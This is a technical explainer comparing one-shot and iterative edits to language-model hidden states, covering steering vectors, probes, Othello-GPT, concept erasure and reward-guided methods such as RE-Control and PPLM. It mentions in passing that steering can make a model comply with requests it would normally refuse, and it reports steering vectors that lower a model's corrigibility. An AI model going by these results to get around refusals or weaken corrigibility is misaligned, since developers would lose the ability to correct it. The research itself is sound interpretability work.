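# Iterative versus one-shot edits to a language model's hidden states

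## What is a hidden-state edit, and what makes it one-shot or iterative?

A hidden-state edit is a change to the numbers that a language model computes between its input and its output. The editor interrupts the computation partway through, alters a vector, and lets the remaining computation run on the altered version, leaving the model's weights (the parameters set by training) unchanged. The aim is usually to change the model's behaviour. Researchers have used such edits to make answers more truthful or less toxic, and to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

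A one-shot edit moves a hidden-state vector once, by a fixed amount, while an iterative edit moves it in many small steps, with the direction recalculated after each one.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model first looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which then pass these vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, a large model from 2020). In each layer, an attention block brings in information from the positions of earlier tokens, and a small neural network then transforms each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix called the output head turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities from which the model draws the next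 token. One complete run is called a forward pass, and a 200-token answer takes about 200 of them.

Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector rather than overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any point, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. If a token's embedding were (1, 0), and the first two layers added (0, 2) and (1, −1), the stream after the second layer would hold (2, 1). Real streams have hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

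A hidden state is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. Many papers call it an "activation." A 32-layer model computes 3,200 of these vectors for a 100-token prompt, and an edit may change one or many of them.

Editing works because of the additive design. Later layers take the stream as their input and have no separate record of where its contents came from, so they process a vector added from outside just as they would another layer's output. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. An edit at layer 13 can therefore influence every layer above it and, through attention, later tokens.

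The most common place to edit a hidden state is the residual stream between two layers, often near the middle of the stack. Some methods edit the output of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, before it joins the stream. Others edit the last hidden state just before the output head, when only one matrix multiplication and a conversion to probabilities remain. All of these methods need white-box access, which is the ability to read and alter a model's weights and hidden states. A customer who sends text to a commercial model and gets text back normally can't make these edits.

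### The one-shot edit

The basic one-shot edit is a single addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original hidden state, and v is the steering vector, which points towards the property someone wants more of. The strength α sets how far the edit moves h along v, and a negative α moves h away from the property.

Researchers usually find v by taking a difference of means. Suppose a researcher wants to make a model more polite, and each of the model's hidden states is only two numbers. The researcher runs three polite sentences through the model and gets the hidden states (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3), whose mean is (4, 2). Three rude sentences give (1, 2), (2, 4) and (0, 3), whose mean is (1, 3). Subtracting the rude mean from the polite mean gives v = (3, −1).

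Suppose a new sentence has the hidden state (1, 2). With α = 1, the edit moves it to (4, 1), close to the polite examples. With α = 0.5, it moves to (2.5, 1.5), about halfway there. With α = 4, it moves to (13, −2), far from all six of the researcher's original states, and there is little reason to expect the later layers to produce useful output from it.

Averaging is meant to cancel variation between sentences that is unrelated to politeness, but it can't cancel a difference that is consistent across the whole collection. If the polite sentences were all longer, v would also encode some length, so the better methods choose their example pairs carefully.

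The edit is one-shot because the method does not check h′ afterwards. The steering vector may still depend on the hidden state. *ODESTEER* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) writes the general case as a + T·v(a), where a is the hidden state, v(a) is the steering vector and T is the strength. This is still a single step because the method evaluates the direction once, at the starting point, and follows it for the full distance.

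### The work of 2023

Four papers from 2023 established the current form of the approach. More recent work, such as *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026), still begins its account of the field with those papers.

Inference-time intervention, the earliest of the four, uses probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from hidden states. A linear probe does this by taking a weighted sum of the state's entries. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained one linear probe for every attention head of LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones. They used data from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Most heads provided almost no useful information, but the best probe correctly classified 83.3% of answers it had not seen. They then shifted the outputs of the most informative heads in the truthful direction while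 the model wrote its answers. This raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1% on the benchmark.

Activation Addition needs much less data. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues took the difference between the hidden states of just two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and added a multiple of it to the residual stream at the input of a chosen layer. In the small model GPT-2-XL, adding a vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt at the best layer raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

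In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) put reading and control into one framework and showed that the same kinds of direction could be used to monitor or change a concept such as honesty. They also warned that a direction that reads a property well may not control it. A probe finds what correlates with the property, but the model's output may depend on something else.

Contrastive activation addition again uses the difference of means, but with far more examples and more closely matched pairs. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used pairs of answered multiple-choice questions that differ only in the final answer letter. For each pair, they subtracted the hidden state at the unwanted letter from the one at the wanted letter, then averaged the results over the whole dataset. Because everything before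 the letter is identical, most unrelated differences cancel out.

In their tests on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, a one-shot edit changed corrigibility more than sycophancy. On questions about corrigibility, a model's readiness to accept changes from its developers, the unedited model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. Adding the vector with α = 1 raised this to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.45. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, fell slightly in both cases, from 0.63 to 0.60 when the vector was added and to 0.56 when it was subtracted. Larger multipliers made the model's free-form writing worse. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of damage oversteering and attribute it to hidden states that lie far from those the model naturally produces.

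### The iterative edit

An iterative edit starts from a score, a function that takes a hidden state and returns a higher number when the state has more of the wanted property. The score can be the output of a probe or a prediction of the reward the finished answer will earn.

The gradient of the score, written ∇s(h), is a vector with one entry for each entry of the hidden state. Each gradient entry is the rate at which the score changes when the matching hidden-state entry changes and the others stay fixed. Together, the gradient entries give the direction in which a very small move raises the score fastest. This direction is based on the score's slope at h, so it may be quite wrong farther away.

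The iterative edit therefore moves a little, computes the gradient again at the new place, and repeats:

h₀ = h

hₖ₊₁ = Π( hₖ + η∇s(hₖ) )

The step size η sets how far each step goes. Π is a projection that keeps the total change within a limit, if there is one. After a chosen number of steps, the model continues from the last state.

The gradient's direction can change between steps. Suppose the score is the product of the state's two entries, so the state (1, 2) scores 2. The gradient is the two entries swapped, which is (2, 1) here. With η = 0.5, the first step leads to (2, 2.5), which scores 5. The gradient there is (2.5, 2), so the second step goes in a different direction and leads to (3.25, 3.5), which scores about 11.4. A one-shot edit along the original gradient with η = 1, the same total η as the two steps, would end at (3, 3) and score 9.

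Suppose now that the edit may move the state no further than a distance of 1 from where it started. The first step above moved it by (1, 0.5), a distance of about 1.12, which is too far. Projection replaces the offending state with the nearest permitted one. When the limit is a ball around the starting point, that simply means shrinking the displacement until its length is 1, so the state becomes roughly (1.89, 2.45). A state already inside the ball stays where it is. Repeated gradient steps with a projection after each are known as projected gradient descent, or PGD, a procedure familiar from adversarial attacks, in which an attacker searches for small changes to an input that make a model fail. (The name says "descent" because the textbook version lowers a loss; raising a score is the same procedure with the sign reversed.)

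"Projection" has another meaning in this literature. Zou and colleagues use it to mean removing the component of a hidden state along a given direction. This is a one-shot edit that doesn't involve a limit on distance.

RE-Control, which Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, is an example of the loop. Its score is a network of two or three layers, trained to predict the complete response's reward from the hidden state. Before the model produces a token, the method starts with a correction of zero, adds a small multiple of the score's gradient, recomputes the gradient at the corrected state, and repeats this a set number of times. The model then generates the token from the corrected state. RE-Control has no projection, so it relies on a small step size and few steps to keep the state near the original. This usually keeps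 the change small but doesn't guarantee a fixed bound. A successor, *Pref-CTRL* (2026), keeps the gradient loop but trains the score on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

### Four processes that share the name "iterative"

Unless qualified, "iterative edit" will mean the loop just described, which takes repeated steps on one hidden state and is the main subject of what follows. Papers also describe three other processes as iterative or as a series of repeated updates, and these can occur without the loop. We can infer little about any of the four from a result about another.

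The search for a steering vector can be iterative even when the edit that uses it is one-shot. Turner and colleagues contrast their method, which computes a vector directly by subtraction, with earlier work that found one by gradient descent. Another method, BiPO, learns its vectors from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The search may take many steps, but those steps change the vector v, not the hidden state h. Once v is fixed, applying it is the one-shot edit h + αv.

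The method of Entesari and colleagues is a borderline case because it runs its search for each prompt at the time of use. It keeps one vector for every position in the response and adds it just before the output head. In each round, it samples several complete responses with the current vectors in place, obtains a reward for each, and uses the rewards to adjust the vectors. The loop therefore responds to the particular input, as RE-Control's does. But within any single response, each hidden state still receives one addition, and the feedback comes from finished texts, so it seems best to count the method as a vector search run at the time of use.

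Corrections can also repeat from layer to layer. Zou and colleagues noticed that when they edited several layers at once, changes in the early layers carried forward and weakened the effect of vectors computed in advance for the later ones. They proposed editing the earliest layer first, recomputing the next layer's vector with that edit in place, and continuing through the later layers in the same way. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea with tools from control engineering. It treats the difference of means at each layer as an error, and each correction combines that error with the errors accumulated over earlier layers and the rate at which the error is changing. People understandably call this feedback iterative, but it edits each layer's hidden state only once, and the model applies a whole layer of its own computation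 between corrections.

A one-shot edit can also be repeated from token to token, changing a different hidden state each time. Panickssery and colleagues add their vector at every position after the user's prompt, and Li and colleagues repeat their shift for each new token until the answer ends. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, add vectors at up to five layers on every generation step. With three layers and a 200-token answer, that makes 600 one-shot additions.

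A method can be iterative in the main sense and also repeat its edit from token to token. RE-Control, for example, takes several gradient steps on one token's hidden state, then starts afresh on the next token's. Whether a method is one-shot or iterative depends on how many times it moves the hidden state at a single token and layer using a freshly computed direction.

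## When is a single step enough?

An iterative edit recomputes its direction after every step, so it can differ from a one-shot edit only if the recomputed direction comes out different. Suppose it never does, and the method returns the same vector v at every hidden state. Splitting an edit of strength T into N equal steps then gives

h + (T/N)v + (T/N)v + … + (T/N)v = h + Tv

which is the one-shot edit. With v = (3, −1) from the politeness example, ten steps of 0.1 take the state (1, 2) first to (1.3, 1.9) and finally to (4, 1), where the single step with α = 1 also ended. The loop does ten times the work for the same result, and there is no discretisation error (the gap between a few large steps and many small ones) for it to reduce.

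If the gradient always points along v, the steps follow a straight line from the starting point, and a one-shot edit of the right strength reaches the same point. This holds even if the gradient gets shorter as the score rises, making the steps unequal. It also holds when the edit must stay within a ball around the starting point. Once the steps reach the edge of the ball, projection returns every further step to the same place, and a one-shot edit with its strength capped at that distance ends there too.

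A single step is enough when the gradient doesn't change direction as the hidden state moves. This is the case for the two most common sources of steering vectors, differences of means and linear probes.

### The difference of means

The difference of means is the gradient of a particular score. Let p₊(h) and p₋(h) be the probability densities of the hidden state h among examples with and without the wanted property. A natural score is the log-density ratio, log p₊(h) − log p₋(h), which is high when h is much more typical of the first group than of the second. Zhao and colleagues treat steering as moving h to increase this ratio, and they work out the simplest case.

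Assume that both groups are Gaussian with identity covariance. This means that each forms a round cloud, in which every entry of the hidden state has variance 1 and varies independently of the others. The clouds differ only in their centres, μ₊ and μ₋. The log-density of the first group is then −½‖h − μ₊‖² plus a constant, and its gradient is −(h − μ₊), an arrow from h to the centre. Subtracting the matching expression for the second group gives

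∇s(h) = −(h − μ₊) + (h − μ₋) = μ₊ − μ₋

The h cancels, which leaves the difference of means at every point.

In the politeness example, the means were (4, 2) and (1, 3), so the gradient is (3, −1) and the score is 3h₁ − h₂ − 5. The state (1, 2) scores −4, so it is about 55 times more typical of rude sentences than of polite ones. The edited state (4, 1) scores 6 and is about 400 times more typical of polite sentences.

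In real hidden states, some directions vary far more than others, and the entries are correlated. If the two groups share a covariance matrix Σ, however, the gradient becomes Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). This usually points in a different direction from the difference of means, but it is still constant, so one step is enough.

The cancellation fails when the groups have different covariances. For example, if the rude sentences vary more than the polite ones, with variance 4 in each entry instead of 1, the gradient becomes −(h − μ₊) + (h − μ₋)/4. At (1, 2), it equals (3, −0.25), which points almost straight along the first axis. At (4, 1), it equals (0.75, 0.5), which is much shorter and points partly along the second axis. A second step can therefore correct the first, and a single step along the original direction can't reproduce the path at any strength.

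### The exact edit for a linear probe

A linear probe with weights w and bias b gives the score w·h + b. Its gradient is w everywhere, so iteration again adds nothing, and here simple algebra also gives the exact distance to move. To bring the score to a target c, the edit has to make up a shortfall of c − w·h − b. Moving by t times w raises the score by t‖w‖², so the right t is the shortfall divided by ‖w‖²:

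h′ = h + (c − w·h − b) w/‖w‖²

If w = (3, 4), b = 0, h = (1, 1) and the target is c = 12, the current score is 3 + 4 = 7, which is 5 below the target. Since ‖w‖² = 25, the edit adds 5/25 = 0.2 times w, or (0.6, 0.8), to give h′ = (1.6, 1.8). The new score is 4.8 + 7.2 = 12. Ten gradient steps with η = 0.02 would reach the same point.

This is also the smallest edit that reaches the target, moving the state a distance of exactly 1. Raising only the first entry would also work, but it would have to rise by about 1.67. Any movement at right angles to w adds length without changing the score.

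Many probes pass the weighted sum through a sigmoid, which turns it into a probability. The gradient's length then depends on the hidden state, but its direction does not. A target probability of 0.9 corresponds to a weighted sum of ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, so the same formula applies with c = 2.2.

*LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) builds a steering method on this result. The user chooses a range of acceptable probe scores, such as a toxicity probability below some threshold. As the model generates text, the method checks the score at each chosen layer. If the score is inside the range, it leaves the hidden state unchanged. Otherwise, it makes the smallest edit that brings the score to the edge of the range.

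The exact edit moves every state in the same direction, but by a distance that depends on the state, which is its advantage over a fixed strength. Suppose the requirement in the example above is a score of at least 12. Adding (0.6, 0.8) to every state raises every score by 5, which brings (1, 1) to exactly 12. But (0, 1) only rises from 4 to 9, which is still too low, and (2, 2) moves from 14 to 19 even though it already met the requirement. The exact edit moves (0, 1) by 1.6 and leaves (2, 2) where it is. A single step can therefore fix some of the failures of fixed-strength steering by choosing the distance better.

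The formula predates language-model steering. *DeepFool* (2015) used it to find the smallest change that takes an input to a linear classifier's decision boundary, which is the case c = 0 when there are two classes. Iteration is needed again when the score's gradient changes direction from point to point, as it does in a neural network, whose boundary is curved. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) explains that the attack then replaces the network near the current point with a linear approximation, takes the exact step for that approximation, and repeats from the new point.

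### From the probe to the output

The exact edit guarantees a probe score, but the model's answer depends on how the remaining nonlinear layers process the hidden state.

Cheng and Amo Alonso first posed the problem as finding the smallest set of edits across all the chosen layers together, but the non-linear computation between layers rules out a closed-form answer. Their method, LiSeCo, therefore solves for each layer separately. They could extend its guarantee from hidden states to the finished text only under strict assumptions, and otherwise rely on experiments.

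The formula also moves the state along the probe's own direction w, which, as Zou and colleagues warned, may not be the direction that controls the output. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three models from different families, each with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They tried a continuous range of directions, from a covariance-adjusted direction of the form Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), which suits a probe, to the plain difference of means. To keep a direction from appearing better just because it disturbed the model more, they compared the directions at the same level of side effect, measured as the change in the model's predictions on unrelated text.

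For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference of means than the direction that probed best was. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. More steps would not help, because every candidate in the range is a constant direction. An iterative edit driven by the probe would follow the same less effective direction as a one-shot edit.

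In some cases, adding the vector has no effect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examined 24 two-valued concepts and found that some were present in the hidden states but did not respond to steering. Its explanation is that the difference of means did not line up with the output head, so adding it hardly changed the scores of the relevant tokens.

### Othello-GPT: the same edit with and without a loop

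The clearest comparison of a loop with plain vector addition comes from a small model that plays Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the mover's own, and the trapped discs then flip to the mover's colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current colour of the discs, including those that have flipped several times.

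Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, with no board or rules. Even so, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. To test whether the model tracked the board internally, the researchers trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, while a non-linear probe with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong.

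They then tried to flip one disc in the model's internal representation of the board. They ran the model up to a chosen layer and took several gradient steps on the hidden state at the latest move to make the non-linear probe's reading match the board they wanted. They let the next layer compute, edited its output in the same way, and continued to the top of the model. They had to repeat the edit because later layers also draw on unedited information that still describes the old board. When they edited only a single layer in one example, the next layer changed the disc back.

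Li and colleagues tested whether the model's predicted moves fitted the altered board by counting, for each position, the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it proposed. Over 1,000 positions that can occur in a real game, the model averaged 0.12 errors with the edits and 2.68 without them. Over another 1,000 positions that legal play can never reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The researchers concluded that the model used its internal representation of the board to choose moves and that this representation appeared to be essentially non-linear. If so, a loop through a non-linear probe would be the natural way to edit it.

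In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that the non-linearity came from the labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and both follow the same rules, so what matters for the next move is whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", and a linear probe then read up to 99.6% of them correctly. A linear probe couldn't read the old labels as well because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. "Mine" means black on one move and white on the next, and a weighted sum can't make that switch.

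With the new labels, editing the board took only addition. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the mover's own, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" vector for that square to the residual stream. They did this at each layer they edited, so the method is a series of one-shot edits rather than a single addition for the whole model. They also tested erasing a disc by adding the "empty" vector. The average errors over their 1,000 test cases were:

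| Edit | Flipping a disc | Erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.723 | 2.73 |
| Gradient steps through a non-linear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Vector addition from a linear probe | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Vector addition matched the loop at flipping and beat it at erasing, so the loop was not needed to control this model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps, because the two methods also use different probes and labels. Li and colleagues needed a non-linear score because their labels did not match the model's own variables. Once the labels matched, a fixed vector for each square was enough.

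Garg's (2026) re-measurement in *How High Is 0.6?* supports this reading. It separated the probe accuracy that comes from the model having worked out the board from the accuracy anyone could get from the list of moves without simulating any flips. A classifier given only who had placed each disc, and when, reached 80% accuracy on the black, white and empty labels. The linear probe for those labels reached only 74%, so its score is no evidence that the model tracks flips. With labels relative to the player, the no-flips classifier reached 81% and the linear probe 99%, which is 92% of the possible improvement (calculated before rounding). Garg did not test editing, but these results show that a linear probe can read the part of the board that depends on flips, provided the labels are relative to the player.

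In Othello-GPT, too, an edit can satisfy the probe without changing the model's output. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own version and also found that it represents the board linearly in terms of "mine" and "yours". They then edited one layer at a time. Edits in the middle layers changed the model's predictions, especially early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no visible effect, although the linear probe was close to its most accurate there, at 99.5%. When Li and colleagues had earlier used gradient steps to edit only the deepest layers, the probe's output matched the new board, but the model's moves did not. They attribute this to too few layers remaining to turn the new board into new moves. Both kinds of edit failed in the same place, and it is hard to see how more gradient steps could have helped when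 the probe's output already matched the new board.

### Removing a concept

Methods for deleting a concept from a model's vectors, rather than adding more of it, also moved from a loop to a formula. The usual aim is linear guarding, which means no linear classifier can predict the concept from the edited vectors better than it could by ignoring them. A typical use is removing gender from the vectors a hiring tool relies on.

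Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then removes from every vector the component along the classifier's weights, so that classifier can no longer use the vectors to predict the concept. It repeats this with new classifiers, each trained on what remains, until training no longer produces a useful one. INLP iterates only to find the edit. The result is a single matrix, and multiplying a vector by it is a one-shot edit.

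Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the final matrix disables every classifier trained along the way. The proof doesn't cover classifiers that the loop hasn't trained, so the user has to find the stopping point by experiment. In their test on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated and female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy.

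The number of rounds depends heavily on which direction each round removes. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, pointed out that INLP's usual classifier sets its direction mainly from the examples nearest the gap between the groups. Removing that direction can leave most of the two groups separated. They removed the difference of means instead, and found that one projection was enough to guard gender, while INLP needed 10 to 15. INLP did better on some measures of word similarity and bias, but adding random projections after their single one produced the same gains. This suggests that INLP's extra rounds were mostly disturbing the vectors at random.

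The politeness example shows why one projection can be enough. Removing the component along (3, −1) moves the polite mean from (4, 2) to (1, 3), where the rude mean already was. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a set of vectors is linearly guarded if and only if every group has the same mean. The proof that equal means are sufficient is short. For any convex loss (the standard kind for training classifiers), a linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if every example sat at its group's mean. If the means coincide, all those points are identical, so the classifier can do no better than a constant guess.

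Many edits make the means equal. Among those that achieve linear guarding with a matrix and an offset, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the smallest average squared change to the vectors. It rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance, removes the directions that correlate with the concept, and undoes the rescaling. The matrix and offset have a closed-form solution, so LEACE needs no training loop. For a concept with two values, it removes at most one direction. In a test on 18 parts of speech in BERT, an older language model with 768-dimensional hidden states, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360, and a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than always guessing the most common one.

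"Linearly guarded" is a statement about average loss, and it guarantees less than the name suggests. In the politeness example, the projection moves all six sentences onto multiples of (1, 3). The multiples are 0.6, 1.1 and 1.3 for the polite sentences and 0.7, 0.9 and 1.4 for the rude ones. Both groups average 1, but a cut-off at 1 still classifies four of the six sentences correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) likewise points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking examples when the group means are equal.

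The guarantee also applies only at the edited layer. To erase a concept throughout a model, *LEACE* fits one edit per layer, from the first layer to the last, with the earlier edits already in place. Zou and colleagues proposed the same approach for steering vectors. Fitting every edit on the unedited model could leave some of the concept behind.

Neither method is guaranteed to work against non-linear classifiers. After the single projection of Haghighatkhah and colleagues, a non-linear classifier still predicted gender with 81.6% accuracy, not much below the 85.0% after INLP. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to remove this remaining information iteratively, using the gradients of a neural-network classifier to move each vector towards the surface where that classifier can no longer tell the groups apart. Because the surface is curved, each projection is exact only for a local linear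 approximation and has to be repeated. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can block every non-linear classifier and still preserve the rest of the information, unless we know in detail how the data arose.

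## How does an iterative edit work, step by step?

When a score's gradient changes direction from place to place, the method has to search for the best edit in a loop while the model runs, because the gradient at the starting point isn't enough to determine it.

### One complete loop

Suppose a 32-layer model has read a prompt and is about to produce the next token, and the edit takes place after layer 16. The loop then goes as follows:

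1. Run the model through layer 16 and pause. Keep a copy of the hidden state at the last position, h₀.
2. Feed the current state to the score function, which returns one number.
3. Work backwards through the score function to get the gradient.
4. Move the state a small distance along the gradient.
5. If the state is now too far from h₀, project it back to the limit. Stop if the score has reached its target or the steps have run out, and otherwise return to step 2.
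6. Put the final state in place of h₀, run layers 17 to 32 and the output head, and draw the token.

The next token brings a new hidden state, and the loop starts again from there.

Step 3 is called backpropagation, and a network with two units is enough to show how it works. The first unit computes h₁ + h₂ − 2 and the second computes h₁ − 1.2, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The score is the first output plus twice the second.

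At the state (1, 2), the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, so the score is 1. The first unit's output rises by 1 when either entry rises by 1, so it contributes (1, 1) to the gradient. The second unit is switched off and a tiny change in the state doesn't affect its output, so it contributes nothing. With a step size of 0.5, the state moves along (1, 1) to (1.5, 2.5), where the score is 2.6.

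That move switched the second unit on. The unit now adds 2 × (1, 0) to the gradient, making it (3, 1), and the next step leads to (3, 3), with a score of 7.6. If the target was 5, the loop stops here. A one-shot edit along the original direction with the same total step size would have ended at (2, 3), with a score of 4.6, because the second unit contributes nothing to the starting gradient.

Limiting the total distance to 2 would change the result slightly. The two steps moved the state by (2, 1), a distance of about 2.24, so projection would bring it back to about (2.79, 2.89). The score there is 6.9, still above the target.

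### Through a probe or through the model

How much computation the loop needs depends mostly on how the score is calculated from the hidden state. If the score is a probe's output, steps 2 to 5 involve only the probe, and the language model stays paused until the loop finishes. If the score depends on the model's output, such as the probability of certain words, each iteration has to run the remaining layers forward and then backpropagate through them.

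A probe with 4,096 inputs and 1,000 hidden units has about 4 million weights. Evaluating it takes about one multiplication per weight, and so does computing the gradient at its input, so each step takes about 8 million multiplications. A hundred steps take about 800 million, which is about a ninth of what a 7-billion-parameter model uses to process one token. A single gradient step through that whole model takes about 14 billion.

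The longer route also needs more memory, because backpropagation uses intermediate values from every layer it passes through. But its score measures the model's output directly, which avoids the failure seen in Othello-GPT, where edits at late layers produced the target probe reading without changing the predicted moves. A probe still has one advantage, because it can learn to predict how good the finished answer will be, and the output at one token reveals little about that.

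### A learned value function

RE-Control computes its score with a value function, a network that takes the hidden state partway through a response and predicts the reward the finished response will receive on average.

To train the value network, Kong and colleagues sampled several responses to each prompt from the unedited model and saved the hidden state at every token. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences, scored each finished response. This score is the training target for the last token, and the target for every earlier token is the value network's own current prediction at the next token. Training reduces the squared difference between prediction and target, and information about the reward gradually spreads from the end of each response to its beginning.

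These targets are based on the Bellman equation, which for this problem means that the current value equals the average value one token later, weighted by probability. If the next token has a 50% chance of leading to a reward of 6 and a 50% chance of leading to a reward of 2, the current value is 4.

The network learns from unedited responses, so it predicts the reward the model would earn with no further edits. Methods from control theory normally alternate between improving the behaviour and re-estimating the values under the new behaviour. Kong and colleagues stop after one round to keep the model close to its original state. The gradient at each token therefore estimates the benefit of an edit there as if no edits followed, even though the method also edits every later token.

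In the paper's experiments, RE-Control edits only the last hidden state, just before the output head. A fixed vector added there would shift a given token's score by the same amount at every position, whatever the text. RE-Control's correction depends on the current state, so it can favour a token in one context and disfavour it in another. The edit does not directly change the model's stored record of earlier tokens, so it can influence the rest of the response only by changing which token comes next.

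Training requires a lot of data, whereas Activation Addition needs two prompts. Kong and colleagues used HH-RLHF, which has 161,000 training examples of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and SHP, which contains preferences between Reddit comments. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) report in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models* that SHP has 349,000 prompts, and that collecting the responses, states and rewards takes storage and training time.

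On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the dataset's preferred ones. Vicuna-7B won 57.6% of these comparisons without edits, 64.3% with a fixed vector and 75.6% with RE-Control. For Falcon-7B the figures were 42.3%, 52.6% and 58.0%. With 300 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of roughly five points, so RE-Control's gain over the fixed vector on Falcon-7B could be chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps, because the fixed vector came from a linear regression on hidden states recorded after the prompt, while RE-Control's non-linear network was trained on states from throughout the response.

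*Pref-CTRL* changes only how the value network learns. RE-Control's training gives each response its own reward and never compares two responses to the same prompt, although both datasets consist of such comparisons. Pref-CTRL adds a margin loss

−log σ( V(preferred) − V(rejected) )

where V is the network's value at the end of each response and σ is the sigmoid. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13. A second added term penalises the squared difference between the values of the model's own finished response and the preferred one, which is meant to prevent over-optimisation.

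With 100 gradient steps per edit, the new training usually helped a little. On SHP with Vicuna-7B, the win rate rose from 66.8% to 73.5% when a Llama model judged the answers, but only from 53.5% to 53.7% when GPT-5.1 did. The test set had 1,000 prompts, so the second gain is two more wins. Most of the other gains were below two percentage points. The margin loss alone sometimes lowered the win rate. On HH-RLHF with a DeepSeek judge, it lowered Vicuna's from 85.4% to 82.5%, and adding the second term raised it to 85.6%.

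### A classifier's gradient

Iterative edits to language models are older than the one-shot methods of 2023. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) used them to steer a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 towards a chosen topic or sentiment. Their method, PPLM, sends the gradient through the language model itself.

PPLM edits keys and values, two vectors that each attention block computes by multiplying a token's hidden state by fixed matrices. The keys determine how much weight a later token gives to each earlier position, and the values supply the information it takes from there. Models store both in a cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Since a new token has no other access to the earlier text, editing the cache changes how that text affects it. Keys and values are linear functions of hidden states, so PPLM's edits are closely related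 to those described above.

For topics, the score needs no training. The user supplies a list of words, and the score is the logarithm of the total probability the model gives to those words as the next token. For sentiment, the score comes from a one-layer classifier applied to the average of the model's last-layer vectors, including one for the token still to come. The method hasn't chosen that token yet, so it feeds the model a probability-weighted average of the possible tokens' embeddings.

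At each token, PPLM starts with no change to the cache. It runs the model forward, backpropagates from the score to the cached vectors, rescales the gradient by a power of its length, and moves the vectors a step along it. It repeats these steps 3 to 10 times, then runs the model forward once more with the edited cache to get the new probabilities.

Dathathri and colleagues found that following the classifier alone soon produced unrealistic text, so they used two safeguards. First, they added a term to the gradient that penalises the KL divergence, which measures how much the edited next-token probabilities differ from the original ones. Second, they blended the two sets of probabilities before drawing the token, with a weight of 0.8 to 0.95 on the edited set.

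Human annotators judged 11.1% of the unedited samples to be on topic, compared with 46.9% of the edited ones. A simpler alternative, generating several unedited samples and keeping the one with the best score, reached only 15.8%. Average fluency fell from 3.60 without editing to 3.39 with it, on a five-point scale.

For sentiment, however, picking the best of several unedited samples worked just as well as editing. The edits raised accuracy from 19.3% to 39.6%, while picking samples reached 41.5%. The edits also lowered fluency from 3.54 to 2.79, and picking samples didn't lower it. GPT-2 often produces negative sentences without any steering, so a few samples are likely to include one, but it rarely writes about a given topic by chance. Using both methods together raised sentiment accuracy to 73.7%.

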